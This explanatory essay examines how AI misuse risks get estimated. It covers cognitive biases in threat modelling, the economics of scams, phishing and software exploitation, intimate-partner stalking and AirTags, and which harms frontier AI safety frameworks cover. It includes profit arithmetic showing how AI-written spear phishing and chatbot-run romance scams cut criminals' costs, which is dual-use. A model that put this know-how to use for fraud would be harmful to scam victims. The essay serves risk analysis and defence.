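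For a rare catastrophe, the author also has to name earlier evidence that would change the estimate, and say by how much. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to do this. The median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. If a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median would rise to 0.7%. When the forecasters learned that the real trial had found no benefit from AI, the median fell to 0.2%.

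No outcome in 2028 could show whether 0.3% or 0.2% was the better estimate. But the forecasters also predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. Repeating the trial could show within a few years that these predictions were wrong, even without an outbreak.

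## How do vivid scenarios and neglected base rates distort risk estimates?

When data about a danger are scarce, experts have to estimate its probability partly by judgement. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have found several systematic errors in such judgements. Most of these errors would make dramatic plots seem more likely than they are and draw attention away from mundane abuse, meaning common, low-skill misuse such as scams, spam and stalking. Some of the classic experiments have held up better than others, and most participants were students, so we can only infer that the results apply to people who assess AI risks.

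### Memorable examples

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. This usually works because common things are easier to remember than rare ones, but it fails when examples are memorable for some other reason.

In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. It is much easier to think of words that start with K than of words with K in third place, such as "ask". In another experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names, made up of either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men or 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 listeners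 who judged whether the list had more men or women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

The letter result has replicated well. *Availability*, an entry in FORRT's database of replication attempts, lists a successful replication from 2016 with about 2,900 participants. Much less evidence supports a later claim that the feeling of ease matters apart from which examples people remember. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, could account for all 200 significant findings in a review of that effect.

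The best-known application to real dangers is *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). In this study, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, compared pairs drawn from 41 causes of death. Strokes killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students thought a stroke was the more likely cause of death. Most students also thought that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which actually killed about 20 times as many.

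Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that news coverage distorted people's estimates of how often different causes of death occur. Their local paper reported 9.6 times as many deaths from homicide as from suicide, although suicide was more common. When they warned a new group of students not to be misled by publicity or by deaths that were easy to imagine, the students' estimates were not noticeably more accurate.

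The link between news coverage and people's risk estimates now looks doubtful. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the 1978 data together with similar studies from Germany and Switzerland. The media overreported dramatic deaths in all three countries, but only the Americans of the 1970s overestimated them compared with less dramatic ones. The combined data were moderate evidence against this tendency. People's estimates were more closely related to the deaths they could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances than to media coverage.

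Another 1978 finding, that people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, has held up better. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005) point out in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* that this pattern appears in many studies of frequency and can occur without biased memory. People who know the true frequencies only roughly will tend to make guesses that are too close to the middle. A similar error in a threat model would make rare attacks and everyday scams look closer in frequency than they are, even if nobody found the attacks especially dramatic.

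### Dread and unfamiliarity

Beginning in the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues surveyed people about how risky they considered various technologies and activities. Students and League of Women Voters members ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30. Professional risk assessors ranked it 20th, and their answers generally followed the number of deaths each caused per year.

Slovic (1987), in *Perception of Risk*, explained much of the public's view of risk with two groups of characteristics. The first, which he called "dread", reflects people's intolerance of risks that seem uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, fatal or unfairly distributed, according to the public health blog The Pump Handle (2013). The second is unfamiliarity, which covers risks that are new, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. An engineered pandemic would score high on both and a fake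 parcel-delivery text low, although far more people will encounter the text.

However, the same students and League members estimated that nuclear power caused the fewest deaths of all 30 in an ordinary year. They ranked it riskiest largely because they could imagine a disastrous year. Slovic therefore argued that the public had a richer idea of risk than the experts, one that included legitimate concerns a death count leaves out.

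This argument is a good reason to put dreaded dangers high on a list, but it doesn't justify treating the list as a forecast of frequency. Dread can also distract people from dangers that are common and severe. According to Bostrom, in *Risk Perceptions*, experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency put indoor radon near the top of 31 environmental problems in 1987. Radon is a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. In polls from about the same time, the public was much more worried about chemical waste.

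### Convincing details

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. The probability that events A and B both happen can't exceed the probability that A happens. People who judge the combination more likely than A alone commit the conjunction fallacy.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, a bright and outspoken 31-year-old woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

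Another of their experiments is closer to threat modelling. In July 1982, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high.

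A motive can have the same effect. Tversky and Kahneman told students about a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation. Among students asked how likely it was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked this above his being a drug addict. Among other students, who were given the same possibility with the motive "to prevent him from talking to the police", the share was 50%. Threat models name an actor and often a motive, so they contain the kind of detail that made this accusation more believable.

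Critics have argued that the Linda problem is misleading because someone might reasonably take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried adding the words "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of respondents still made the error. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that probability has no clear meaning for a single person like Linda, and that such errors largely disappear when the question is about frequencies.

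The 1983 experiments partly support Gigerenzer. When the researchers asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the combination. When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% did. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins accepts that many of the proposed heuristics have weaknesses but thinks Gigerenzer went too far in attacking the findings themselves. Cheng, Fong and colleagues ran a replication with 1,032 participants to test the claim that the error comes mostly from ambiguous wording. Their results for the Linda problem supported Tversky and Kahneman.

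A better objection to the Istanbul experiment is that the two groups saw different questions, so no individual forecaster contradicted themselves. Analysts who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic crisis that the others had overlooked, which would make their higher estimate reasonable. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show whether 0.47% was too high or 0.14% too low.

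### A plot with six steps

The arithmetic of a long plot is often surprising. Suppose that to black out a city, attackers must recruit a skilled partner, get into the power company's network, stay unnoticed, reach the control system, write software that works on it and keep engineers from quickly restoring power. Suppose also that each step has a 70% chance of success if the earlier ones have succeeded. Every step is more likely to work than to fail, but the whole plot probably fails:

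0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.12, or 12%

The attackers' overall chance of success falls to 5% if each step has a 60% chance, and rises to 26% if each has an 80% chance. A workshop that slightly overestimates their chances at every step will therefore greatly overestimate their overall chance.

But 12% is the probability that one attempt at this particular plot succeeds. If ten groups tried ten different plots, each with an independent 12% chance, the probability of at least one success would be about 70%. A blackout can therefore be likely even if each story about one is improbable. Tversky and Kahneman also warned that people who judge by scenarios tend to rate an outcome that follows from one chain of likely steps as more probable than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways.

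The essay *Burdensome Details* recommends being wary of the word "and" in a forecast and substantially lowering the estimate when a forecast combines two details. It also suggests that the Istanbul forecasters could have considered other possible reasons for a break in relations, which would have helped with both kinds of error.

### Neglected base rates

People easily forget a base rate when they have a striking description of the case at hand. In 1973, Kahneman and Tversky told one group that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random, and estimated the probability that each described an engineer. The average estimate was about 50% in the group told there were 30 engineers and about 55% in the group told there were 70.

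The estimates should have differed far more. If a sketch justifies a 50% estimate that the man is an engineer when 30 of the 100 people are engineers, it justifies about 84% when 70 of them are. Without a sketch, people used the base rate correctly and answered 30% and 70%. But when they were given a sketch with no useful information about the man's profession, they answered about 50%.

In 1980, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel studied why people neglect base rates. In one of her problems, 85% of a city's taxis are blue and 15% are green. A taxi hits someone at night and drives off, and a witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says it was green. The most common answer is that there is an 80% chance the taxi was green. The right answer is about 41%, because most taxis are blue and the witness would mistake 20% of those for green. Bar-Hillel concluded that people ignore base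 rates when they seem less relevant than the other evidence. If the problem says instead that blue taxis cause most of the accidents, people give the base rate more weight.

AI companies face the same problem when they look for dangerous users. Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 is malicious, and that a warning sign, such as a certain kind of question, appears in the conversations of 90% of malicious users and 1% of the others. Out of a million users, 100 are malicious and 999,900 are not:

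malicious users with the sign: 100 × 90% = 90

other users with the sign: 999,900 × 1% = 9,999

share of flagged users who are malicious: 90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99 in 100 flagged users are therefore innocent, even though the sign sounds reliable. OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 text had a milder version of this problem. If 1 user in 100 were malicious, a rate more plausible for petty abuse than for terrorism, about 48% of the users flagged by the same sign would be malicious. Someone who reads a single alarming conversation and forgets the base rate will therefore be much more mistaken about terrorists than about spammers.

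In 1995, Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people 15 problems of this kind. People solved 16% of them correctly when the problems used percentages and 46% when they used counts of people, as in the calculation above. Gigerenzer and two other colleagues had found in 1988 that people made more use of the base rate in the engineer problem when they drew the sketches from an urn themselves. These results show that base-rate neglect depends heavily on how the problem is presented, but not that a clearer presentation eliminates it, since people still got more than half of the problems wrong when given counts.

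### A threat-modelling workshop

Suppose a dozen specialists spend a day listing the ways people could misuse a new chatbot. They start with past disasters, as developers often do, so a famous nerve-gas attack or computer worm is fresh in their minds. If Pachur is right about the role of personal acquaintance, cases they know personally may affect their estimates even more. A security engineer may know dozens of people who have dealt with break-ins and nobody who has admitted to losing their savings in a romance scam.

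Dread would then keep the group focused on pandemics and blackouts. As the group adds a culprit, a motive and a sequence of steps to an attack scenario, the conjunction fallacy would make the scenario more convincing. "A fraudster uses the chatbot to translate messages" needs no such detail, so it may stay a single line on the whiteboard. Finally, someone might show the group a suspicious conversation from an earlier model. If nobody asks how many innocent students and scientists ask similar questions, the conversation will look like strong evidence that the user was a terrorist.

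This account is plausible, but it combines results from experiments that were testing other things. Expertise would probably not remove the biases altogether. Tversky and Kahneman gave doctors questions about patients' symptoms, and on average 91% of them committed the conjunction fallacy. But those doctors answered alone, while people in a workshop can correct one another and look up figures.

Some of the same psychology could lead people to overestimate mundane abuse, since everyone at the workshop has received spam and hardly anyone has met a bioterrorist. In experiments published in 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found that people who learn about a gamble by repeatedly trying it tend to give rare outcomes too little weight. Specialists who deal with scams every day could therefore underestimate the risk of a catastrophe.

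Forecasting the results of Active Site's laboratory trial is closer to what a threat modeller does. The forecasters and specialists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with language models. This is the error one would expect if they found the story of an amateur virus-maker too convincing, but a simpler explanation is that they took the models' high scores on written virology tests as a guide to laboratory work.

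Researchers could test the workshop account directly by randomly assigning AI security specialists to estimate the probability of either a broad harm, such as a costly attack on a hospital, or the same harm with a detailed culprit and plot. Higher estimates for the detailed version would show the same inconsistency as in Istanbul. To find out whether specialists also underrate mundane abuse, the researchers would need to ask them how often they expect various harms to occur, then later compare their answers with victim surveys.

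### The case for vivid scenarios

A new technology has no record of misuse, and the frequency of older harms may be a poor guide to what people will do with it. Before 2013, the recorded rate of drone smuggling into American prisons was presumably close to zero. A forecaster who relied on that rate would have missed the harm, but one who imagined a smuggler with a camera drone outside a prison wall could have seen how easy the smuggling would be.

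People who rely on experience can also fail to imagine anything worse than what they have seen. In their 1973 paper, Tversky and Kahneman cited the geographer Robert Kates's study of people who managed land on flood plains. Recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that concerned these managers. Kates blamed much of the difficulty in controlling floods on people's inability to imagine floods unlike those that had already happened. A detailed story about an unprecedented flood might have corrected this, even if the details were improbable.

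A scenario can also show which part of a system to change. Someone who wrote out, step by step, how a user might get Grok to undress a stranger in a photo on X would have noticed how few obstacles there were, which they could not have learned from the number of fake nudes made with older tools.

Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on its probability, but they objected to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities. Writing out the six-step plot can help a power company find a weak point in its network, and the company may want to fix that weakness even if the plot has only a small chance of success. But the plot is little help in deciding whether blackouts will be more common than fraud. Forecasters also need to know how often people attempt each, and reference classes,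 discussed later, are one place to start.

Scenarios can describe mundane abuse as well as catastrophes. At the 2019 hearing on deepfakes, Danielle Citron's account of what had happened to Rana Ayyub was as vivid as Adam Schiff's imagined video of a candidate taking a bribe, and it was closer to the abuse that became common. A workshop could write an equally detailed story about a teenager whose classmates pass around a fake nude, or a pensioner who spends weeks talking to a scammer. These stories would be open to the same biases, and their details would still make them less probable, but they would give mundane abuse some of the attention that dramatic plots usually get.

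## Why do few possible attacks become common?

People in a threat-modeling workshop can establish that an attack would work without asking whether anyone would find it worth repeating. Criminals who want money need attacks that make a profit on average, counting failed attempts, and most weaknesses in people and software don't allow that. This explains much of the gap between possible and common attacks and helps to show what AI has changed, though it explains fraud much better than spying, terrorism or harassment.

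### An attack has to pay on average

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, two Microsoft researchers, Florêncio and Herley (2011), asked why most careless internet users escape harm if, as security experts often say, a system is only as strong as its weakest link. About two billion people were using the internet, most of them carelessly, yet estimates put the share who had an account hijacked in a year below 5%. In one survey, 90% of people used the same password for several accounts, and nearly all of them must have done so without having an account hijacked.

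Few possible attacks become common because a criminal who attacks strangers in bulk can't see who has which weakness. Suppose that 1% of a bank's customers use their dog's name as their password, and that a program can find the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. The criminal then gets into one account for every million customers tried. If a hundred criminals have the same idea, they all get into the same account and, unless the bank stops the transfer, have to share the money. People with bad passwords are therefore safe as long as most other people have different bad passwords, or good ones.

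A simplified version of the calculation is:

profit = N(pG − c) − F

N is the number of targets, p the share of attempts that bring in money, G the average gain from a success, c the cost per target, and F the fixed cost of getting started, such as writing software. Suppose a spammer sends a million messages at a tenth of a cent each, one in 100,000 succeeds, each success brings in $500, and there is no fixed cost:

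1,000,000 × (0.00001 × $500 − $0.001) = $4,000

If the messages become 90% cheaper, the spammer's profit rises to $4,900. If the success rate doubles instead, the profit rises to $9,000. Cheaper messages add little because the spammer was spending only $1,000 on them.

Lower costs matter more for targets and criminals that were not profitable before. The spammer needs an average gain of $100 per victim to break even at the original price, but only $10 at the lower price. Targeting a population whose victims lose $50 each would have lost the spammer $500 per million messages, but now yields a profit of $400. Fixed costs also keep out newcomers. A beginner who pays $10,000 for software must reach 2.5 million people to recover the money, but only 25,000 if an AI tool reduces the cost to $100.

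A fall in costs can therefore create many more victims while adding little to an established criminal's profit. It raises the number of actors and attempts in the earlier formula for expected harm, and capability tests don't measure either number. Newcomers would offset some of this growth by competing for the same victims and making people more wary.

### Why a scam can benefit from looking like one

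Most people recognise an email from a Nigerian official with a secret fortune as a scam. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, found that 51% of the scam emails in an online collection mentioned Nigeria, and another 34% mentioned a different West African country. He argued that using such a recognisable story helps the scammer. The first email costs almost nothing to send, but each reply leads to days or weeks of correspondence, which is wasted if the person becomes suspicious before paying. An absurd story puts off nearly everyone who would eventually have seen through it.

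Imagine that a plausible email attracts 1,000 replies and 20 of those people eventually pay $2,000 each, while an absurd one attracts 100 replies and 10 people pay. Each reply costs the scammer $50 in labour:

plausible: 20 × $2,000 − 1,000 × $50 = −$10,000

absurd: 10 × $2,000 − 100 × $50 = $15,000

The absurd email finds half as many victims but is the only one that makes money. Filtering also becomes more important as suitable victims get rarer. In one of Herley's examples, their share of the population falls tenfold, from 10% to 1%, and the number found by the scammer's most profitable strategy falls about 24-fold, because it pays to pursue only the most promising targets.

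Herley supported this argument with a model rather than evidence from scammers, who may simply copy emails that have worked for others. But interviews with people inside more recent scams show that scammers do filter their targets. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors, from Southeast Asian compounds that run romance and investment scams. Workers had to find out a target's job, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations, and the team then decided whether to continue. In one division of about 300 people, 87% did this early messaging and trust-building.

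If a chatbot can do that work, filtering loses much of its purpose. At $1 per reply instead of $50, the plausible email in the example above would earn $39,000 and the absurd one $19,900. Scammers would then have good reason to write more believable messages and pursue people they used to ignore, including poorer ones.

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot could build trust. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners they believed to be human, one of which was a language model. 46% complied with a request from the model, compared with 18% for the human. The sample is very small, and agreeing to a request in a study is much easier than handing over one's savings. The result still suggests that scammers could spend less on long conversations without becoming less persuasive. Real gangs have automated only part of the conversation, as in the Indonesian dating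 scam, where people and automated replies took turns.

### Most software flaws go unused

Software security offers a large test of the economic account, because researchers publish tens of thousands of flaws a year and attackers can choose among them. *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild* (2024) quotes an estimate that attackers have been seen exploiting 2% of published flaws. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) used a stricter measure, counting only flaws added to the catalogue of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Of about 38,500 flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, 92 were added within 30 days and 40 more in the following 180 days, or 0.3% in total. The true share is higher, since the catalogue includes only documented exploitation.

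Attackers do not reliably choose the most severe flaws. Martinuz and Ceravolo imagined a security team that could examine only 5% of the flaws 30 days after publication, and asked how many of the 40 later additions it would catch. Picking at random would have caught about two. Picking the flaws with the highest scores on CVSS, the standard severity scale, would have caught five. Picking by EPSS, which estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, would have caught 16.

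The five were partly a matter of luck, because so many flaws had the same severity score, 9.8 out of 10, that most places on the team's list depended on how it broke ties. Other ways of breaking them would have caught anywhere from three to nine. For flaws published in early 2026, ranking by severity caught four of 11 and ranking by EPSS caught three, but these numbers are too small to show that either was better.

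*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) estimated that patching by severity score alone would reduce risk by only about 3%. The scores can still be accurate, because they describe a flaw's characteristics and the damage it could do. Treating them as a forecast is the same mistake as reading a list of catastrophes as a prediction of common harms. Exploitation is also hard to forecast for EPSS, a system designed to do it. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) reports that EPSS had given fewer than 20% of exploited flaws a probability above 50% at any time before they entered the catalogue.

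Attackers leave so many flaws alone partly because a working exploit takes a lot of effort to develop. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) reasoned that this upfront effort leads criminals who attack in bulk to put off writing new exploits. They predicted that these criminals would tend to use a single flaw in each version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to take up new ones. A large dataset on real mass attacks supported the predictions. A second exploit for the same program presumably adds few victims as long as the first still works on computers that nobody has updated.

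### Phishing written by AI

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2014) divides attacks into those whose cost hardly grows with the number of targets, such as ordinary phishing, and those that require work on each target. It puts spear phishing, which uses personal information about the recipient, in the second group. That classification was reasonable in 2014, but language models can now do much of the work for little money.

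In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built a tool that searched the web for information about a person, then wrote and sent them a personalised email. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, who expected targeted marketing emails but did not know that the researchers would track whether they clicked a link. An ordinary phishing email got 12% of recipients to click. An email written by human experts and the fully automated emails both got 54%, and AI emails that a person had checked got 56%.

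A year earlier, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) had reported click rates of 30% to 44% for emails by GPT-4 and 69% to 79% for emails designed with an expert method. The two studies used different emails and participants, so the levels aren't directly comparable, but the gap between AI and the experts had clearly narrowed. It is less certain that the gap had closed, because the later study had only about 25 people in each group and could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points.

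Heiding and colleagues also estimated the profits. The table uses their middle assumption about how many clicks bring in money, with a criminal's time valued at average Russian wages.

| | Human expert | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients who click | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Clicks that bring in money | 2.35% | 2.35% |
| Gain per success (G) | $136 | $136 |
| Expected gain per target (pG) | $1.73 | $1.72 |
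| Cost per target (c) | $2.75 | $0.14 |
| Profit per target | −$1.01 | $1.58 |

The success rate is practically the same in both columns, and the whole difference comes from cost. Researching a person and writing to them by hand took about half an hour, while using the AI models cost about four cents. Heiding and colleagues put the fixed cost of building the tool at $16,120, for 260 hours of work. At $1.58 per target, a criminal would need to email about 10,200 people to recover it. Under their lowest assumption about how many clicks bring in money, the criminal would need to email more than 54,000.

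The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human experts because it counts 30 minutes of their time for each target, when they sent the same email, about interdisciplinary research, to all 25 people in their group. Dividing the 30 minutes among 25 people lowers the cost to about 12 cents each, and the experts then earn slightly more per target than the AI. Heiding and colleagues expected a single email to work badly on a larger and more varied group, which is plausible. AI's advantage is therefore in writing to thousands of different people rather than to a few similar ones.

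Choosing a good subject can also make a large difference without AI. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews an experiment with 7,225 students in which 13.3% clicked on average, but 37.3% did so when the email threatened their course registration. More recent work on AI-written phishing suggests that personal details help. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people found AI emails based on public social media posts less suspicious than real phishing emails, and the more personalised ones aroused less suspicion. But people who rate an email in a study are already looking for something wrong with it, so their ratings are a poor measure of whether they would click.

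### Which terms has AI changed?

The cost per target, c, has fallen most, but mainly for attacks that used to need skilled labour for each victim. Mass spam was already so cheap that AI could save its senders very little. The success rate, p, has risen for criminals who can now send personalised messages instead of generic ones. There is much less evidence that AI deceives people better than a skilled human.

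The fixed cost, F, has probably fallen too, since coding agents could now write much of the tool that took Heiding and colleagues 260 hours. AI has done less to increase N, the number of people a criminal can reach. Spam filters start to block an internet domain after about 100 emails, so the sender must keep buying new domains. Propagandists had similar trouble reaching people.

G is limited too. As Herley pointed out, banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief with a stolen password still needs a "money mule", someone who receives the money and sends it on irreversibly. Heiding and colleagues left out the time this takes, so they probably overestimated the profits. Cryptocurrency has made it easier to collect money from victims, but language models had little to do with that change.

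If AI had greatly increased successful phishing, complaints should have risen. Heiding and colleagues cite about 300,000 phishing complaints to the FBI in 2023, and the 2025 total was more than a third lower. People may have stopped reporting routine attempts and may not recognise the best ones, but the fall is still hard to reconcile with a large increase.

There is no sign yet of a jump in the number of flaws that attackers exploit, either. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's data, about 14 of the flaws published in each month of 2025 entered CISA's catalogue within seven months. The figure was about 15 for the first three months of 2026, even though much of the follow-up period came after the announcement of Mythos Preview in April. However, each flaw enters the catalogue only once, so this count would not show a large rise in attacks that use the same flaws. Such a rise might come from individuals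 taking on work that would once have needed a team, like the criminal who used Claude to extort money from at least 17 organisations.

More attacks need not mean proportionally more break-ins. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, modelled a target with several layers of defence, all of which an attacker must get through. If each of n layers fails with probability f, and attackers make N independent attempts, then:

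chance of at least one break-in = 1 − (1 − fⁿ)^N

With ten layers of defence that each fail 43% of the time, five attempts have about a 0.1% chance of causing a break-in. If AI allowed a million times as many attempts, 17 more layers would bring the chance back to about 0.1%. Lohn considers increases of this kind relatively small, and a bank might be able to add that many layers. A pensioner who gets a call from a scammer has far fewer than 27. The calculation also holds only if the layers fail independently, and one stolen password may get an attacker through several at once.

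### Attackers who don't want money

Florêncio and Herley's analysis excludes attackers who know their victim or act out of revenge, curiosity or a desire for fame, as well as the long, targeted campaigns that states often run. These attackers don't need an attack that is profitable across a million strangers. An abusive former partner knows the dog's name and cares about only one account, so a weak password based on that name becomes a serious danger even if it was safe from criminals. The people who used Grok to undress women in photos also often had a particular victim in mind, and most had no financial motive.

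Revenge, secrets and political effect could be counted as part of G, but nobody can measure them well enough to predict which attacks will be worthwhile, and with a large enough G the formula could explain any attack. A terrorist might spend everything on a single attempt that a thief would consider a terrible investment. So the rarity of an attack among profit-seeking criminals is weak evidence that a state or a fanatic won't try it.

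Costs still matter to such people because their money and time are limited. Suppose someone spends $1,000 on threatening messages to frighten as many people as possible. If each message costs a tenth of a cent and one in 100,000 frightens its recipient, the sender frightens ten people. If messages become 90% cheaper, the sender frightens a hundred. The same price cut raised the spammer's profit by less than a quarter, so cheap AI could increase some kinds of harassment much more than it increases the profits of established criminals.

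## How do experts' training and remit decide which harms are considered?

Computer security specialists were trained to keep outsiders out, so they long paid little attention to abusive partners, who often know the victim's passwords and sometimes own the victim's phone. In frontier AI, experts' remit matters more than their training. Developers' main safety frameworks cover only catastrophic harms, which excludes most fraud, sexual imagery and emotional dependence. Other teams, working under other policies, are responsible for those harms and have sometimes failed to deal with them before release.

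### Attackers who know the password

Security engineers usually imagine an attacker who has to get past the login screen, for example by exploiting a software flaw. In *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed, Palmer and colleagues studied attackers who simply log in. They held focus groups in New York City with 39 women whose partners had abused them, and interviewed 50 professionals who help such women, including social workers, lawyers and police officers.

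Twenty participants described abusers who had bought the victim's phone, and 27 described abusers who controlled the victim's accounts, often through a shared family phone plan. One woman's husband had registered her phone in his own name, and the phone company refused to change the registration. Other abusers guessed passwords, forced victims to reveal them, or tracked victims with ordinary apps such as Find My Friends.

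Freed and colleagues used the term "UI-bound adversary" for an attacker who does harm through the same user interface that everyone else uses. They found 27 types of attack, many of which took little technical skill. Better encryption doesn't stop someone whom the system already treats as an authorised user.

The study doesn't show how common these attacks are, because the researchers recruited women who had already sought help. In a survey by the National Network to End Domestic Violence, reported by the Seattle radio station KUOW, 50% of organisations that help victims said abusers used phone apps to stalk victims, and 41% said abusers used GPS tracking. These are shares of organisations, not victims, but they suggest such abuse was familiar to people who worked with victims. Presumably, few of those people took part when engineers wrote their threat models.

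### Apple's AirTag

Apple foresaw that people might use its AirTag for stalking but prepared mainly for the wrong kind of stalker. The AirTag is a $29 tracker, about the size of a large coin, for finding things like keys. Nearby Apple devices pick up its Bluetooth signal and report its location to the owner. When Apple launched it in April 2021, iPhones warned their users if a stranger's AirTag was travelling with them. An AirTag away from its owner for three days also made a noise when it moved.

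These measures work best against a stranger who slips a tracker into someone's bag. A partner who lives with the victim comes near the AirTag every night, so the three-day delay never runs out. Android phones gave victims no warning. Apple shortened the delay to between 8 and 24 hours that June and released an Android app in December, but the app found a tracker only if the user thought to scan for one. Android phones began giving automatic warnings in July 2023.

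In 2022 the news site Motherboard obtained 150 reports that mentioned AirTags, from eight American police departments. In 50 of them, a woman had called the police because her phone had warned her about a tracker, and half of these women suspected a man they knew, such as a former partner. Police reports leave out victims who never discovered the tracker, so they can't show how often the warnings failed.

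In Apple's defence, stalkers could already buy other trackers, many of which gave no warning. Once Apple had partners in mind as attackers, it could also design a defence against the wider problem. Safety Check, an iPhone feature released in 2022, lets people quickly cut off others' access to their location or accounts.

### Which risks count in frontier AI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tests its most capable models for three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. An ability gets onto this list if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

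- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a route from the ability to the harm.
- Measurable: tests can track the ability closely.
- Severe: the harm could reach the threshold mentioned earlier, of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: people could not already do this, at the same scale or cost, with tools from about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it from following.

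Most common harms don't meet the severity criterion. The $893 million in AI-related losses that people reported to the FBI for 2025 would have to grow more than 200-fold to reach $200 billion. Emotional dependence would probably also fail the last criterion, because it develops slowly and a company can intervene. Fraud and sexual imagery might well meet the four criteria other than severity, since AI has made both much cheaper than they were in 2021.

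OpenAI's original list in December 2023 included persuasion. The company removed it in April 2025, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI kept its ban on political manipulation and continued to investigate influence operations. According to Fortune (2025), some safety experts praised the wider revision for its clearer risk categories, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, had concerns.

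Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Both companies had access to much the same research on persuasion, so the difference probably came from their criteria.

Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The other two lists in the table come from public bodies. The European Union's Code of Practice shows developers how to comply with the EU AI Act, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

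| Framework | Main risks | How severe the harm must be |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic | Misalignment, automated AI research, biological and chemical weapons | Catastrophic |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Severe |
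| EU Code of Practice | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and others that the developer identifies | Significant effects that can spread widely |
| California's SB 53 | Expert help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes by unsupervised models, models that evade control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |

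None of the five lists includes ordinary fraud. SB 53 comes closest. Its serious crimes include theft by deception, but only if a model commits it without meaningful human oversight and one incident causes more than $1 billion in damage. The AI-related losses reported to the FBI averaged about $40,000 per complaint. A million frauds of that size would cost about $40 billion, but they wouldn't count as a catastrophe under SB 53 if they were separate incidents.

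Only the EU Code addresses sexual imagery and emotional dependence, and it doesn't list them among its main risks. Its examples of other risks to consider include non-consensual intimate images and threats to public mental health. Developers judge for themselves whether such a risk is serious enough to manage under the Code.

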